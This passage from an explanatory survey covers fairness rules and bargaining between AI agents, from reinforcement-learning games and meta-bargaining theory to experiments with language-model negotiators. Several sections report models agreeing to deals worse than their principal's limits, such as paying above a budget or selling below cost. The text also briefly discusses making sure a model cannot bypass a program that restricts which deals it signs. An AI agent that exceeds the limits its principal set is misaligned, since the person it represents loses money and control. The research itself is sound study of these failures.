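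When the agents followed different rules, they scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 in the other, probably because the rules conflict only if the disadvantaged agent is the inequity-averse one. If that agent is utilitarian, it never takes the extra coins that its partner would have allowed, so there is nothing to punish. In the concert game, the agents failed in both arrangements because neither got anything unless they made the same choice.

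These experiments show that separately trained agents can fail to cooperate because their rules differ, but not how often this would happen. In the concert game, utilitarian training sometimes produced the equal outcome, and the researchers discarded those runs. The zero payoffs therefore come only from agents that had learned different rules. In the coin game, LOLA produced mostly egalitarian policies. The researchers labelled the less egalitarian ones "utilitarian" and found little extra failure when agents from the two groups played each other. The networks were small, and the tit-for-tat agents knew each other's payoffs exactly. The working draft and the paper also share authors, algorithms and the concert game, so neither independently replicates the other.

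### Agents that accept more than one rule

Stastny and colleagues call an agent "norm-adaptive" if it can follow different rules in different circumstances. Their version starts with one rule from a list and picks again at random from that list if the other agent seems to be following a different rule. It punishes the other agent only after ruling out a disagreement over rules.

In the concert game, such agents failed only when their lists had no rule in common. In the coin game, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 when the second agent accepted either rule, and to 0.91 when the first agent did. But the score doesn't show which agent's principal benefited. An agent that accepts both rules follows the inequity-averse one whenever its opponent accepts only that rule.

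The working draft shows what this flexibility costs. Before playing the concert game, each agent announces which rules it accepts. If the two lists overlap, the agents pick a shared rule at random, and otherwise each follows its own preferred rule. These are the average payoffs:

| Rules A accepts | B accepts only utilitarian | B accepts only inequity-averse | B accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only utilitarian | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
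| Only inequity-averse | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Both | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If both agents are flexible, A gets 3 and B gets 1.5. But A could then get 4 by accepting only the utilitarian rule, and B could get 2 by accepting only the inequity-averse rule. If each accepts only its preferred rule, they both get nothing. The payoffs resemble those in the game of chicken.

Suppose A thinks B is flexible with probability p and otherwise insists on the inequity-averse rule. Insisting on the utilitarian rule gives A an average of 4p, and being flexible gives it 3p + 2(1 − p). Insisting is therefore better if p is greater than 2/3, and the same threshold applies to B. A principal gains more from deploying an inflexible agent as flexible agents become more common.

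This problem doesn't arise if the agents care only about making the same choice. When both concerts are worth 1 to each agent, accepting every option is never worse than accepting only one.

Stastny and colleagues also derive a limit on how well agents can do against strangers without being exploitable. Suppose A's policy belongs to an equilibrium in which both agents follow the utilitarian rule, and B's belongs to one in which both follow the inequity-averse rule. A would get 2 by complying with B's rule, and B would get 1 by complying with A's. Neither can do better against the other's policy, so when the two policies meet, A gets at most 2 and B at most 1. If an agent's policy reliably beats this limit, it can't be part of such an equilibrium, and some opponent has a reason to exploit it.

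Agents can also do much worse than the limit. If each agent permanently punishes the other after the first departure from its own fairness rule, they end up punishing each other forever.

### Different weights waste resources

In the concert game, the agents lose everything because their choices don't match. Treutlein proved that agents following different fairness rules can also waste resources when their choices don't have to match.

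The theorem concerns agents whose contributions to each principal's utility add together. Suppose principals A and B each own a machine that can work for both of them. Each machine can produce x units of utility for A and y for B, as long as x² + y² is at most 100. Each agent chooses how to use its principal's machine by maximising a weighted sum of the two utilities.

If A gives its own utility a weight of 4 and B's a weight of 3, A's machine produces 8 units for A and 6 for B. If B gives its own utility a weight of 4 and A's a weight of 3, B's machine produces 6 units for A and 8 for B, so each agent gets 14 units in total. But A's machine could give up 0.03 units for A to produce about 0.04 more for B, and B's machine could do the reverse, so both agents would gain about 0.01. They can keep making such trades until both machines use the same weights. If A's and B's utilities are weighted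 equally, each agent gets about 14.14 units.

Treutlein's theorem generalises this example. If all the agents maximise the same weighted sum, with positive weights, the result is Pareto efficient. If any two use different weights and each agent's set of possible contributions has a smooth boundary, the result is not Pareto efficient. The smoothness condition matters because, at a corner of the boundary, slightly different weights can still lead to the same choice.

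The theorem applies to bargaining solutions because every efficient point maximises some weighted sum of the utilities. If the frontier is smooth, the point determines the weights. An agent that aims for the Nash solution and one that aims for the egalitarian solution will therefore usually act as if they weighted the utilities differently, even if neither computes a sum.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the agents' loss, which is only about 1% in the example. If each agent ignored the other completely, the machines would produce (10, 0) and (0, 10), and each agent would lose about 29% of what it could have had. In the concert game, where the theorem doesn't apply, the agents lost everything. How much agents lose by disagreeing about fairness depends on whether one agent's contribution is useful without the other's.

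Agents could avoid the waste by agreeing to maximize the same sum of their utilities. One proposal is to divide each agent's utilities by a measure of how much they vary before adding them. Treutlein objects that this can leave an agent worse off than it would be without cooperation. In one of his examples, the four possible outcomes are worth (0, 0), (−3, −1), (−1, 3) and (−4, 2), and the agents would get (0, 0) without a compromise. Both agents' utilities vary by the same amount, so dividing by it doesn't change which sum is largest. The largest is at (−1, 3), which the first agent would refuse because it gets 0 without a compromise. Treutlein therefore prefers to choose a point with a bargaining solution and derive the weights in the sum from that point.

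### A rule that strangers might both choose

The agents still need to choose the same bargaining solution, but Treutlein's agents can't communicate. He argues for the Nash solution as their Schelling point, partly because of its axioms and partly because others are likely to discover it. Maximising the product of the gains is a simple idea, economists found it early, and models of haggling also lead to it. His Google Scholar searches consistently found more than ten times as many papers for the Nash solution as for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

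Treutlein also compares the two solutions in a case with three agents, two of whom have the same goal. Cooperation produces one extra unit of utility, which can go to the shared goal or to the third agent's goal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution splits the unit equally between the two goals. The Nash solution gives two-thirds to the shared goal, and Treutlein thinks this is right because three agents with separate goals would get a third each. But the same property lets a principal gain by registering one agent as two.

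The popularity argument is weaker than it looks. Treutlein acknowledges that the Nash solution may owe some of its prominence to being published first and to Nash's fame. Agents with a different history might favour a different solution. Agents that learned from human behaviour might also find another division more obvious, such as the equal money splits common in Paris and Tokyo.

Agents that choose the same solution must also measure gains from the same disagreement point. Treutlein leaves open whether that point should reflect what each agent would do for itself or what each could threaten. With more than two agents, a subgroup can sometimes do better by abandoning the Nash solution and cooperating only with each other.

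The argument works best for agents that must choose a rule without knowing whom it will favour. Once principals know the details of a negotiation, each has a reason to prefer the axioms that favour its side. Nalebuff makes this point about the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky axioms, and cites Eric van Damme's 1986 procedure for settling such disputes.

### A contest between rules

In van Damme's procedure, from *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (1986), each agent keeps its own rule and demands what it would get under that rule. If the demands are incompatible, the agents remove every outcome that gives either of them more than it just demanded, then apply their rules again to what remains.

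In the capped version of the machine-time example, suppose A uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B uses the Nash solution. A first demands 66.7 hours and B demands 50. In the second round, A can therefore get at most 66.7 hours instead of 100, while B can still get at most 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution divides the hours in the ratio of these two maximums, so A now demands 57.1.

| Round | Most that A can still get | A's demand | B's demand |
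|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 66.7 | 50 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 57.1 | 50 |
| 3 | 57.1 | 53.3 | 50 |
| 4 | 53.3 | 51.6 | 50 |

If A can still get at most a hours, it next demands 100a/(a + 50) hours. The demand's distance from 50 roughly halves in each round, so the division approaches 50–50.

B's demand never changes because the Nash solution satisfies IIA, whereas A's demands keep reducing its own best possible outcome.

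If B had also used the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the agents would have agreed immediately on 66.7 hours for A and 33.3 for B. B gains by switching to the Nash solution, so it is not an equilibrium here for both agents to use the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Van Damme proved that the Nash solution is the only rule that is an equilibrium choice in every bargaining problem.

This result covers only rules that satisfy efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and risk sensitivity (a party never loses when its opponent becomes more risk-averse). Agents using other rules may never agree. In the double-value version, suppose A uses the egalitarian solution and demands 66.7 hours, while B uses the Nash solution and demands 50. Both solutions satisfy IIA, so neither demand ever changes and the agents never agree. Van Damme's theorem excludes this case because the egalitarian solution isn't scale-invariant.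 Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, designed a different game that also supports the Nash solution but allows all bargaining solutions and any number of players.

Another procedure, from *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992), improves the disagreement point in each round instead of removing outcomes, until the result is efficient. One way to do this is to guarantee each agent the smaller of the amounts that the two rules would give it. In the capped version, A would be guaranteed 50 hours and B 33.3, which leaves 16.7. Both rules split the remaining hours equally, so A ends up with 58.3 hours and B with 41.7.

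A would therefore prefer this procedure, and B would prefer van Damme's. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* also points out undesirable properties of van Damme's procedure and of a similar one by Youngsub Chun. Agents that can't agree on a fairness rule may not agree on a procedure for choosing one either. The owner of the machine could impose a procedure, but could also impose a fairness rule directly.

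### Refusing some unfair offers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2013 a way for agents with different ideas of fairness to cooperate without inviting exploitation. Under his proposal, an agent sometimes accepts an offer it considers unfair, but not often enough for the other side to profit from making it.

Suppose B thinks an equal split of 100 hours is fair, but A demands 70. If B accepts with probability p, A gets 70p hours on average. This is less than the 50 hours A would get by asking for an equal split as long as p is below 5/7, or about 71%. At 70%, A expects 49 hours. B can accept more often when the demand is closer to an equal split. The limit is 5/6 for a demand of 60 and just over 98% for a demand of 51.

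The agents therefore lose little from a small disagreement. Refusing every unfair offer would make the negotiation fail completely over a one-hour difference, while accepting every offer would give A a reason to demand 99 hours.

An agent can't easily gain by pretending to think a larger share is fair. If B claims to deserve 90 hours and A considers 50 fair, A accepts with a probability below 5/9, so B expects less than 50 hours. When the agents sincerely disagree, however, both lose hours. In the capped version, an A that sincerely follows the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution demands 66.7 hours. A B that follows the Nash solution accepts with a probability just below 75%, so on average A gets about 50 hours and B about 25.

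The agents could get the same protection and lose fewer hours on average if they were able to waste hours deliberately. If B accepted a deal that gave A slightly less than 50 hours, gave B 33.3, and left the rest unused, A would still gain nothing from its larger demand. B would get 33.3 hours instead of an average of 25.

B's refusals have to be credible. Once A has made its offer, B would rather have 30 hours than nothing, so if B reconsidered at that point, it would always accept. B's principal could program the refusals in advance, but this only works if A's principal knows about the program before choosing A's demand. A can't tell from a single negotiation whether B accepts 70% of the time or always, but it could find out from a record of many negotiations or by inspecting the program.

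### Programs that can read each other

Agents that can inspect each other's programs can make commitments that depend on what they find. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer used this idea in 2022 to define a safe Pareto improvement, in which the agents agree to change how they play so that neither ends up worse off, whatever they would otherwise have done.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* gives the example of two parties that would otherwise fight a war over some territory. They could instead commit to a lottery in which each party's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. This would spare them the damage of fighting without changing either party's chances. It works only if both know those chances and choose the same alternative to war. The original disagreement about fairness can return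 at this point, because one party might accept only this lottery while the other accepts only a fair coin toss.

The same post summarises a 2024 result by Anthony DiGiovanni and colleagues that doesn't require the agents to coordinate on an improvement. It guarantees each agent at least its payoff from its least favourite efficient outcome. This pair of payoffs is called the Pareto meet minimum.

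In the concert game, A gets 2 from its least favourite efficient outcome and B gets 1 from its own, so the guarantee is (2, 1) instead of (0, 0). This is also the limit on what unexploitable agents can get from strangers with a different rule. In the capped version of the machine-time example, A is guaranteed 50 hours, which B couldn't use anyway, and B is guaranteed none. In the basic version, the guarantee is zero for both, which is no better than having no deal. But if A can impose a loss of 40 units on B when the talks fail, the guarantee protects B from that loss. The guarantee rules out outcomes that are worse for both sides than giving in, and the agents' demands still determine the division.

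DiGiovanni and colleagues take any program a principal might choose and modify it so that the principal would like it at least as well. If all the principals use their modified programs, everyone gets at least the guaranteed amount. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal includes a joint procedure with the same guarantee, but no proof that each agent would want to take part.

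The result requires several assumptions. The principals commit to their programs independently, and none treats its own choice as evidence about what the others will choose. Everyone knows the commitments are credible. Each agent knows all possible strategies and what every outcome is worth to everyone. No principal believes that changing its program will make the others bargain more aggressively.

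Conditional commitments may help relax the assumption that payoffs are known. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (2023) studies agents that reveal private information only if the other side's program makes a suitable commitment. If an agent departs from the agreed plan, the others punish it without revealing anything. Every efficient outcome that each agent would accept, given what it knows at the start, can then be an equilibrium. That leaves many possible divisions, so the agents still have to choose one.

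Commitments by language models are harder to make credible because nobody can read a model's bargaining strategy from its code. Principals could instead put the commitment in a short program that controls which deals the model can sign. The other side would need to verify that this program is actually in use and that the model can't bypass it.

The assumption about aggressive bargaining, which Center on Long-Term Risk calls mild, could fail in the concert game. Suppose a clash between incompatible rules now gives A 2 and B 1 instead of nothing. If A insists on the utilitarian rule, it gets 4 against a flexible B and 2 against a B that insists on the inequity-averse rule. If A is flexible, it gets 3 and 2 respectively. B also does at least as well by insisting, whatever A does. If both principals expect the guarantee to apply, they have less reason to deploy flexible agents, and two inflexible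 agents would get 2 and 1 instead of the 3 and 1.5 that flexible agents could get.

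## How language-model agents bargain

The agents in the concert game learned only one small game. Language models can bargain over almost anything in ordinary sentences, but nobody can look up the rule they use to divide things. Researchers therefore study them much as they study people. A prompt gives each model a role, the value of each outcome and the result of not agreeing. The models then exchange messages until they reach a deal, give up or run out of turns.

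Researchers designed most of these experiments to find out which model gets the best deals, and few of them to test bargaining axioms. The results still provide some evidence about efficiency, individual rationality and symmetry, but much less about scale invariance and IIA.

### Missed deals

When two agents haggle over one price, every deal between the seller's cost and the buyer's value is Pareto efficient, because any other price would leave one of them worse off. The agents lose value only when they miss a possible deal, so the share of possible deals they complete measures efficiency.

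Models do well by this measure. Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament among five models from 2025: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek's V3. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. When a profitable deal existed, they reached agreement 86% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and its role. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) found agreement rates of 79% to 96.5% among 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

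Deal rates now differ too little to separate the best models. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TERMS-Bench, a set of 1,800 price negotiations against a programmed opponent. The leading models closed almost all the feasible deals but differed in how much of the gain they kept. TERMS-Bench also includes negotiations in which no price could benefit both sides. Reaching agreement in these counts as a failure, so a high overall deal rate can be a bad sign.

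A competition at MIT showed how much the deal rate can depend on instructions. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited 253 people to write prompts for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and each negotiated with every other over a lease, a job contract and the price of a chair. An early version of the paper covers about 120,000 negotiations, and MIT Sloan reports more than 180,000 for the published version.

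Agents with warm prompts, which stressed friendliness and empathy, reached deals more often. In the lease and job negotiations they also produced more total value, but only because fewer of their talks failed. Among talks that ended in a deal, warmth made no significant difference to total value. Stronger models may benefit less from such prompts, since they already miss few deals.

When agents negotiate several terms at once, they can agree to a deal even though another would be better for both. For example, a candidate who cares most about the start date and an employer who cares most about salary should each give way on the other's priority, but they may compromise halfway on both.

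*PieArena* tested this with a job negotiation from a business-school course. Pairs of business students averaged 0.874 on a normalised scale of joint gains. Two copies of GPT-5 averaged 0.960, while Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.800 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.754. The researchers then added software that made each model keep track of the other side's preferences and plan before every message. This raised Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.903 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.860 but barely changed GPT-5's score. With the software, no model was significantly worse than the students.

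### Showing agents each other's values

If agents miss deals because each hides what it wants, telling each one the other's values should help. In November 2026, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues tested this in *Who Should Know What?* with ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. In most experiments, copies of the same model bargained with each other, each instructed to maximise its own gain.

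In a trading game, each of two agents holds plenty of a resource that the other prefers. In an auction, three buyers and three sellers each name a price once. The buyer with the highest price is paired with the seller with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. Each pair trades if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Some agents knew only how the other ranked the resources in the trading game, or who had the higher values and costs in the auction, while others knew the exact values. The table gives the total gain as a percentage of the largest possible.

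| Setting | Model | Rankings only | Exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Trading | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trading | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Trading | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

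In the trading game, exact values helped some models and hurt others. But a deal with a lower total gain can still be Pareto efficient. Suppose A has two units of X and B has two units of Y. A values each X at 1 and each Y at 3, while B values each X at 3 and each Y at 1. If they swap everything, each gains 4, for a total of 8. If A gives only one X for both units of Y, A gains 5 and B gains 1. The total falls to 6, but no other deal would help one of them without hurting the other.

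In one of the published conversations, two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 did the same thing, swapping two units for two when they knew only rankings and one for two when they knew exact values. The first swap achieved 100% of the possible total and the second 75%. GPT-6 Sol's averages shifted in a similar way. In markets that gave the second agent more room to press for a one-sided deal, knowing exact values raised that agent's gain by 11.1 percentage points of the possible total and cut the first agent's by 22.5. In the example with X and Y, the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions and the utilitarian rule all choose the full swap over the one-sided deal, although the one-sided deal is also efficient.

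The losses in the auction are waste, because buyers and sellers who could both have gained didn't trade. When they could see exact values, sellers on all ten models asked for prices further above their costs, and buyers on nine of the ten bid further below their own values. The same waste can occur in Nash's demand game. Agents who know how much there is to gain still have to agree on how to divide it.

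Exact values are more useful when a good trade is hard to find. With ten resources instead of two, exact values raised the total for nine of the ten models compared with rankings alone. GPT-5.1's total rose from 64% to 80%. A designer can also give the exact values to a mediator instead of the opponents. When a mediator proposed the trade with the largest total and the agents could only accept or refuse it, the agents got nearly all the possible gains, even in markets where direct negotiation worked better with rankings.

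### Deals worse than no deal

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that typically costs $1,000. The buyer's agent agreed to pay $900, which violates individual rationality if the phone was worth at most $500 to the buyer. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the experiment behind the Stanford article, tested nine models, from GPT-3.5 to o3, and found that selling agents made the matching mistake of selling below cost.

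Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had seen similar errors around that time. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, they had people and models trade coloured chips in groups of three. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro often proposed trades that would have cost them money by their own valuations.

Such errors were rarer in the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues. Each model accepted a loss in less than 1% of negotiations when a profitable deal existed, but when none existed, how often a model did so depended on its opponent. GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of its negotiations with o3 as the buyer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. As a seller, o3 never did. A principal who has tested an agent only against mild opponents therefore can't assume that it will stay within its limits against a tougher one.

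The experimenters' choices also partly explain these low rates. The tournament prompts required each model to calculate its gain before accepting an offer. In *PieArena*, 95% to 100% of the models' agreements were at least as good for them as their fallbacks, but the researchers had first excluded models that failed to walk away from a negotiation with no good deal.

Newer models still sometimes try to accept losing offers. In the haggling experiments by Erdogan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 8.9% of negotiations when it knew nothing about the other side's value, in 5.6% when it knew only whether a profitable deal existed, and never when it knew the other side's exact value. This difference is odd because an agent needs only its own value and the price to recognise a loss, and Claude Sonnet 5 always had both.

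Agents that refuse losses can still reach inefficient outcomes. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had three copies of a model represent three groups. One copy requested a plan, and another chose one plan for all three to vote on. If anyone voted no, every group got its fallback. The table shows one of the games.

| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group |
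|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| The plan requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| The plan proposed | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |

The requesting group vetoed the proposal, so everyone got the fallback. But two other plans would have benefited all three groups, and one of them would have given the proposer's group 16 points more than the fallback.

Ali ran 60 such games with the Qwen3-Next-80B model. Only six ended in a deal. When Ali also showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, 31 did. Picking a plan at random would have put a mutually beneficial one to the vote about half the time, so even the proposers with this help did no better than chance. The voters, by contrast, made no mistakes. Across both versions, they approved all 37 proposals that helped everyone, and the group facing a loss vetoed the other 83. (Each voter saw its own payoff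 next to its fallback, and Ali had chosen a model that passed a test of such votes.)

Putting the requested plan directly to a vote would have offered everyone a gain in all 60 games. This simple protocol change might therefore help more than a better proposer, though Ali didn't test it. Dropping the veto is a worse remedy. In an earlier experiment with GPT-4.1, 15 of 24 proposals passed under majority rule in games where the groups' interests conflicted, and one group lost points each time. Only two passed under unanimity, and both helped everyone.

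### Equal positions and unequal models

In a price negotiation, each dollar that one side gains comes from the other, so a symmetric rule splits the gain equally. The next table shows the average shares in the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, counting only negotiations that ended in a valid deal. The last column averages the two roles.

| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Average |
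|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 77% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 73% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 58% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 50% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 58% | 41% |

The split of the gain depended heavily on which models were bargaining. When Gemini 2.5 Flash bought from o3, it kept less than 12%. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. o3 then made the largest concessions. Despite this hard bargaining, it had the highest deal rate in both roles, as well as the largest shares.

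The agent's role also mattered. When o3 bargained with itself, the seller got 68% of the gain. This may be partly because the seller always named the first price, and partly because both agents could look up past prices. If an item had sold for between $50 and $100, the experimenters set the seller's cost between $30 and $45. With a cost of $40 and a buyer willing to pay $90, a price of $65 would split the gain equally, while $75, the middle of the past prices, would give the seller 70%. But DeepSeek V3 divided the gain almost equally with itself under the same conditions, so these conditions don't always produce an unequal split.

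The loss from using a weaker agent looks larger as a share of profit than as a share of price. Stanford HAI reports that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more, while sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit. On a $1,000 item that cost the seller $600, a 2% change in price is $20, or 5% of the profit. The seller's model still mattered more than the buyer's. Among deals with GPT-3.5 on the other side, the average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points between the best and worst sellers, but by only 2.6 between the best and worst buyers.

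*PieArena* also matched GPT-5 against business students at the end of a negotiation course. In 68 completed negotiations over the price of a property, GPT-5 got 60% of the gain. The students always played the seller, so the experiment can't fully separate the model's skill from the advantages of buying. In 40 negotiations over a job with seven terms, each side played both roles, and the students got 54% of the gain, which is not significantly different from half. The students had just been coached in this kind of negotiation, and GPT-5 had the planning software, so neither result shows how an unaided person would do against an unaided model.

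A principal may struggle to make up for a weaker model with better instructions. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), researchers reran a market of agents dozens of times and found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Instructions still matter when the models are the same. In the MIT competition, when agents reached a deal, those with dominant prompts claimed more of the gain and those with warm prompts claimed less.

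### Who makes the last offer

The protocol can also cause an unequal split. In the haggling game by Erdogan and colleagues, a buyer and a seller exchange two, four or six messages, and the last message can only be an acceptance or a refusal, so whoever starts also makes the final offer. If both agents know the exact values and care only about their own gains, the starter should wait for that final offer and take almost everything, however long the talks last.

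With two messages, GPT-5.1 came close to this prediction. Its sellers got 97% of the gain when they started and less than 1% when they didn't. With six messages, those figures were 75% and 33%, while Grok 4.7's sellers kept much more of the advantage of starting, getting 99% and 17%.

The researchers score each deal by its Nash product, so an equal split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores 0.36. As the number of messages rose from two to six, Claude Opus 5.5's average score rose from 0.24 to 0.92, and GPT-6 Sol's from 0.06 to 0.83. If every deal behind an average had been the same, the split would have moved from 94–6 to 64–36 for Claude Opus 5.5, and from 98–2 to 71–29 for GPT-6 Sol. Both models therefore used less of the starter's power than a self-interested player would, as people did in the York experiment.

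Disclosing exact values made some models agree more often but divide the gain less equally. With four messages, GPT-5.1 reached a deal in 70% of negotiations when it knew only whether a profitable price existed, and in 93% when it knew the exact values. But its average score among those deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24. Newer models don't consistently do better. With six messages and failed talks counted as zero, disclosure raised GPT-6 Sol's score from 0.71 to 0.83 and lowered GPT-5.1's from 0.77 to 0.57. Grok 4.7's score fell from 0.71 to 0.17, although its predecessor, Grok 4.3, improved.

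### Responding to a fallback

The standard solutions predict that an agent with a better fallback gets a better deal, but few experiments with language models vary only the fallback. TERMS-Bench sets every fallback to zero, and in the price negotiations by Erdogan and colleagues, neither side gains anything without a deal.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues tested buyer agents with five budgets for each product, ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. Agents with large budgets settled more readily, while those with small budgets got bigger discounts on the same products.

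Part of this is automatic, since a buyer who can spend only $800 can't close a deal at $900. The rest would make sense if the budget equaled the product's value to the buyer. For a product that cost the seller $600, the Nash solution would then set the price at $800 for a buyer with a $1,000 budget and at $900 for one with $1,200. But the prompts described the budget only as a spending limit, instructed the buyer to get the lowest possible price, and didn't reveal the budget to the seller. Buyers with larger budgets therefore seem to have conceded more without any pressure from the seller. A principal might do better by giving an agent a tight limit and raising it only if the talks fail.

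A cleaner test would follow Anbarci and Feltovich's Aberdeen experiment by changing one agent's fallback, keeping everything else the same and measuring how much the division moved. The experimenter could also vary whether the agent keeps its fallback during the talks or gets it only by leaving, to find out whether models distinguish a disagreement payoff from an outside option.

### The untested axioms

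There appears to be no published experiment that directly tests scale invariance or IIA with language models. Two results come near.

Bergemann and colleagues compared bargaining over cheap and expensive items. As a buyer, o3 kept 44% to 50% of the gain at every price level, while Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 17% when the buyer's limit was lowest and 30% when it was highest. This comparison doesn't test scale invariance, because both sides' stakes grow together when the item costs more. The egalitarian solution violates scale invariance, yet it would also divide the gain in the same proportion on a $20 item and a $2,000 item. To test scale invariance, an experiment would have to multiply only one agent's payoffs.

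Varying the buyer's budget nearly tests IIA. Lowering the limit from $1,200 to $1,000 rules out only prices above $1,000. If the agents would have agreed on $850 under the higher limit, IIA requires them to agree on $850 under the lower one. The larger discounts at lower budgets suggest that a limit can affect the price even when it doesn't exclude the likely agreement. This evidence is weak because the prompts didn't include the product's value to the buyer, so the buyer's utility from each price is unknown.

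Roth and Malouf's experiments with lottery tickets would be easy to repeat with language models. The experimenter could show both prizes to both agents, hide them, or cap the number of tickets that one agent may receive. An equal split of tickets in every version would be consistent with scale invariance and IIA, while equal expected winnings would suggest that the models had learned the human preference for equal money.

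In the chip game run by Qian and colleagues, people mostly offered about as many chips as they asked for. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did not show this preference and sometimes offered five chips for one, which suggests that older models hadn't learned every human bargaining habit. The players didn't know what chips were worth to one another, so the game can't show whether the models would have equalised money.

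### Prompts, self-play and payoff tables

The same model can bargain very differently in two experiments. o3 had the highest deal rate in the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, but a below-average rate at every budget in the experiment by Zhu, Sun and colleagues. The tournament prompts included advice to open aggressively and then concede in shrinking steps, so o3's success with that pattern partly reflects how well it follows advice. Neither experiment shows how o3 would bargain without instructions, and o3 may have no fixed way of bargaining apart from them.

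Measured deal rates can also depend on how researchers identify agreements in the transcripts. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) first thought that free conversation produced far fewer deals than a structured protocol. After they corrected errors in the software that detected agreements, one model's success rate in free conversation was about 97%.

In self-play, copies of one model bargain with each other. Because the copies share the same habits, they may settle easily on a division that a stranger would reject, as the LOLA agents did in the concert game. Self-play also hides differences in bargaining strength between models, because a model that plays both roles against itself always averages half of the gain. The high joint gains in *PieArena* and most of the results on disclosure come from self-play.

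Erdogan and colleagues repeated part of their work with a different model on each side, using all six pairings of Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.1. In price negotiations with little to gain, exact values improved the average score of every pairing. When there was a lot to gain, exact values lowered the scores of all three pairings that included GPT-5.1, by 13 to 28 percentage points, as they had when GPT-5.1 negotiated with itself.

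Each model gets a payoff table in its prompt that lists exactly what every outcome is worth. A real agent has to find out what its principal wants, which would probably be the hardest step in practice. *PieArena* scores deals by adding up points for each term, but acknowledges that people often can't state their preferences this way. Some people, for example, refuse to trade money against safety at all.

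Points also aren't utilities in Nash's sense. If a prompt assigns 60 points to one deal and 100 to another, the experimenter doesn't know whether the model treats the first as equal to a 60% chance of the second. Experiments that divide points therefore can't show that models violate an axiom about utility, just as experiments that divide money can't show that people do. With language models, researchers could check how points relate to utility by asking each model thousands of questions about lotteries, and also learn whether its answers are consistent enough to define a utility function.

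### Building the axioms in

Designers can try to enforce the axioms, for example by restricting the conversation. Albayaydh and Zhao wrote software that checks each offer against the rules of a bargaining protocol before delivering it. With structured offers, both models they tested reached a deal in all 30 trials. Free conversation had already produced deals in about 97% of trials with one model and 93% with the other, which left little room for improvement.

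Agents may not bid honestly even when an auction's design makes honesty their best strategy. In another experiment with such an auction, one model bid its exact value in all 30 trials. The other did so in only one, though its bids were usually close. In every trial, the item still went to the bidder who valued it most.

A second approach generates the division directly. In *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026) used a diffusion model, the type of system behind many image generators. Their model takes each party's disagreement payoff, budget and priorities as input. It starts from random numbers and removes noise in steps until it has a utility for each party.

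A diffusion model trained on human agreements will reproduce their faults, including missed gains. Singh and colleagues therefore correct the model's estimates, but only during the final denoising steps, because earlier estimates are too noisy to guide usefully. At each of these steps, the program calculates a penalty that grows if either party gets less than its disagreement payoff, if the product of the parties' gains is too small, or if the pair of utilities lies off the Pareto frontier. It then moves the utilities in the direction that reduces the penalty fastest.

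The table compares the system with and without these corrections. The percentages compare the average product of gains with the product at the Nash solution.

| Data | Without corrections | With corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 artificial problems | 24.3% | 99.4% |
| CaSiNo: people dividing food, water and firewood | 5.6% | 54.2% |
| Deal or No Deal: people dividing books, hats and balls | 67.5% | 88.7% |

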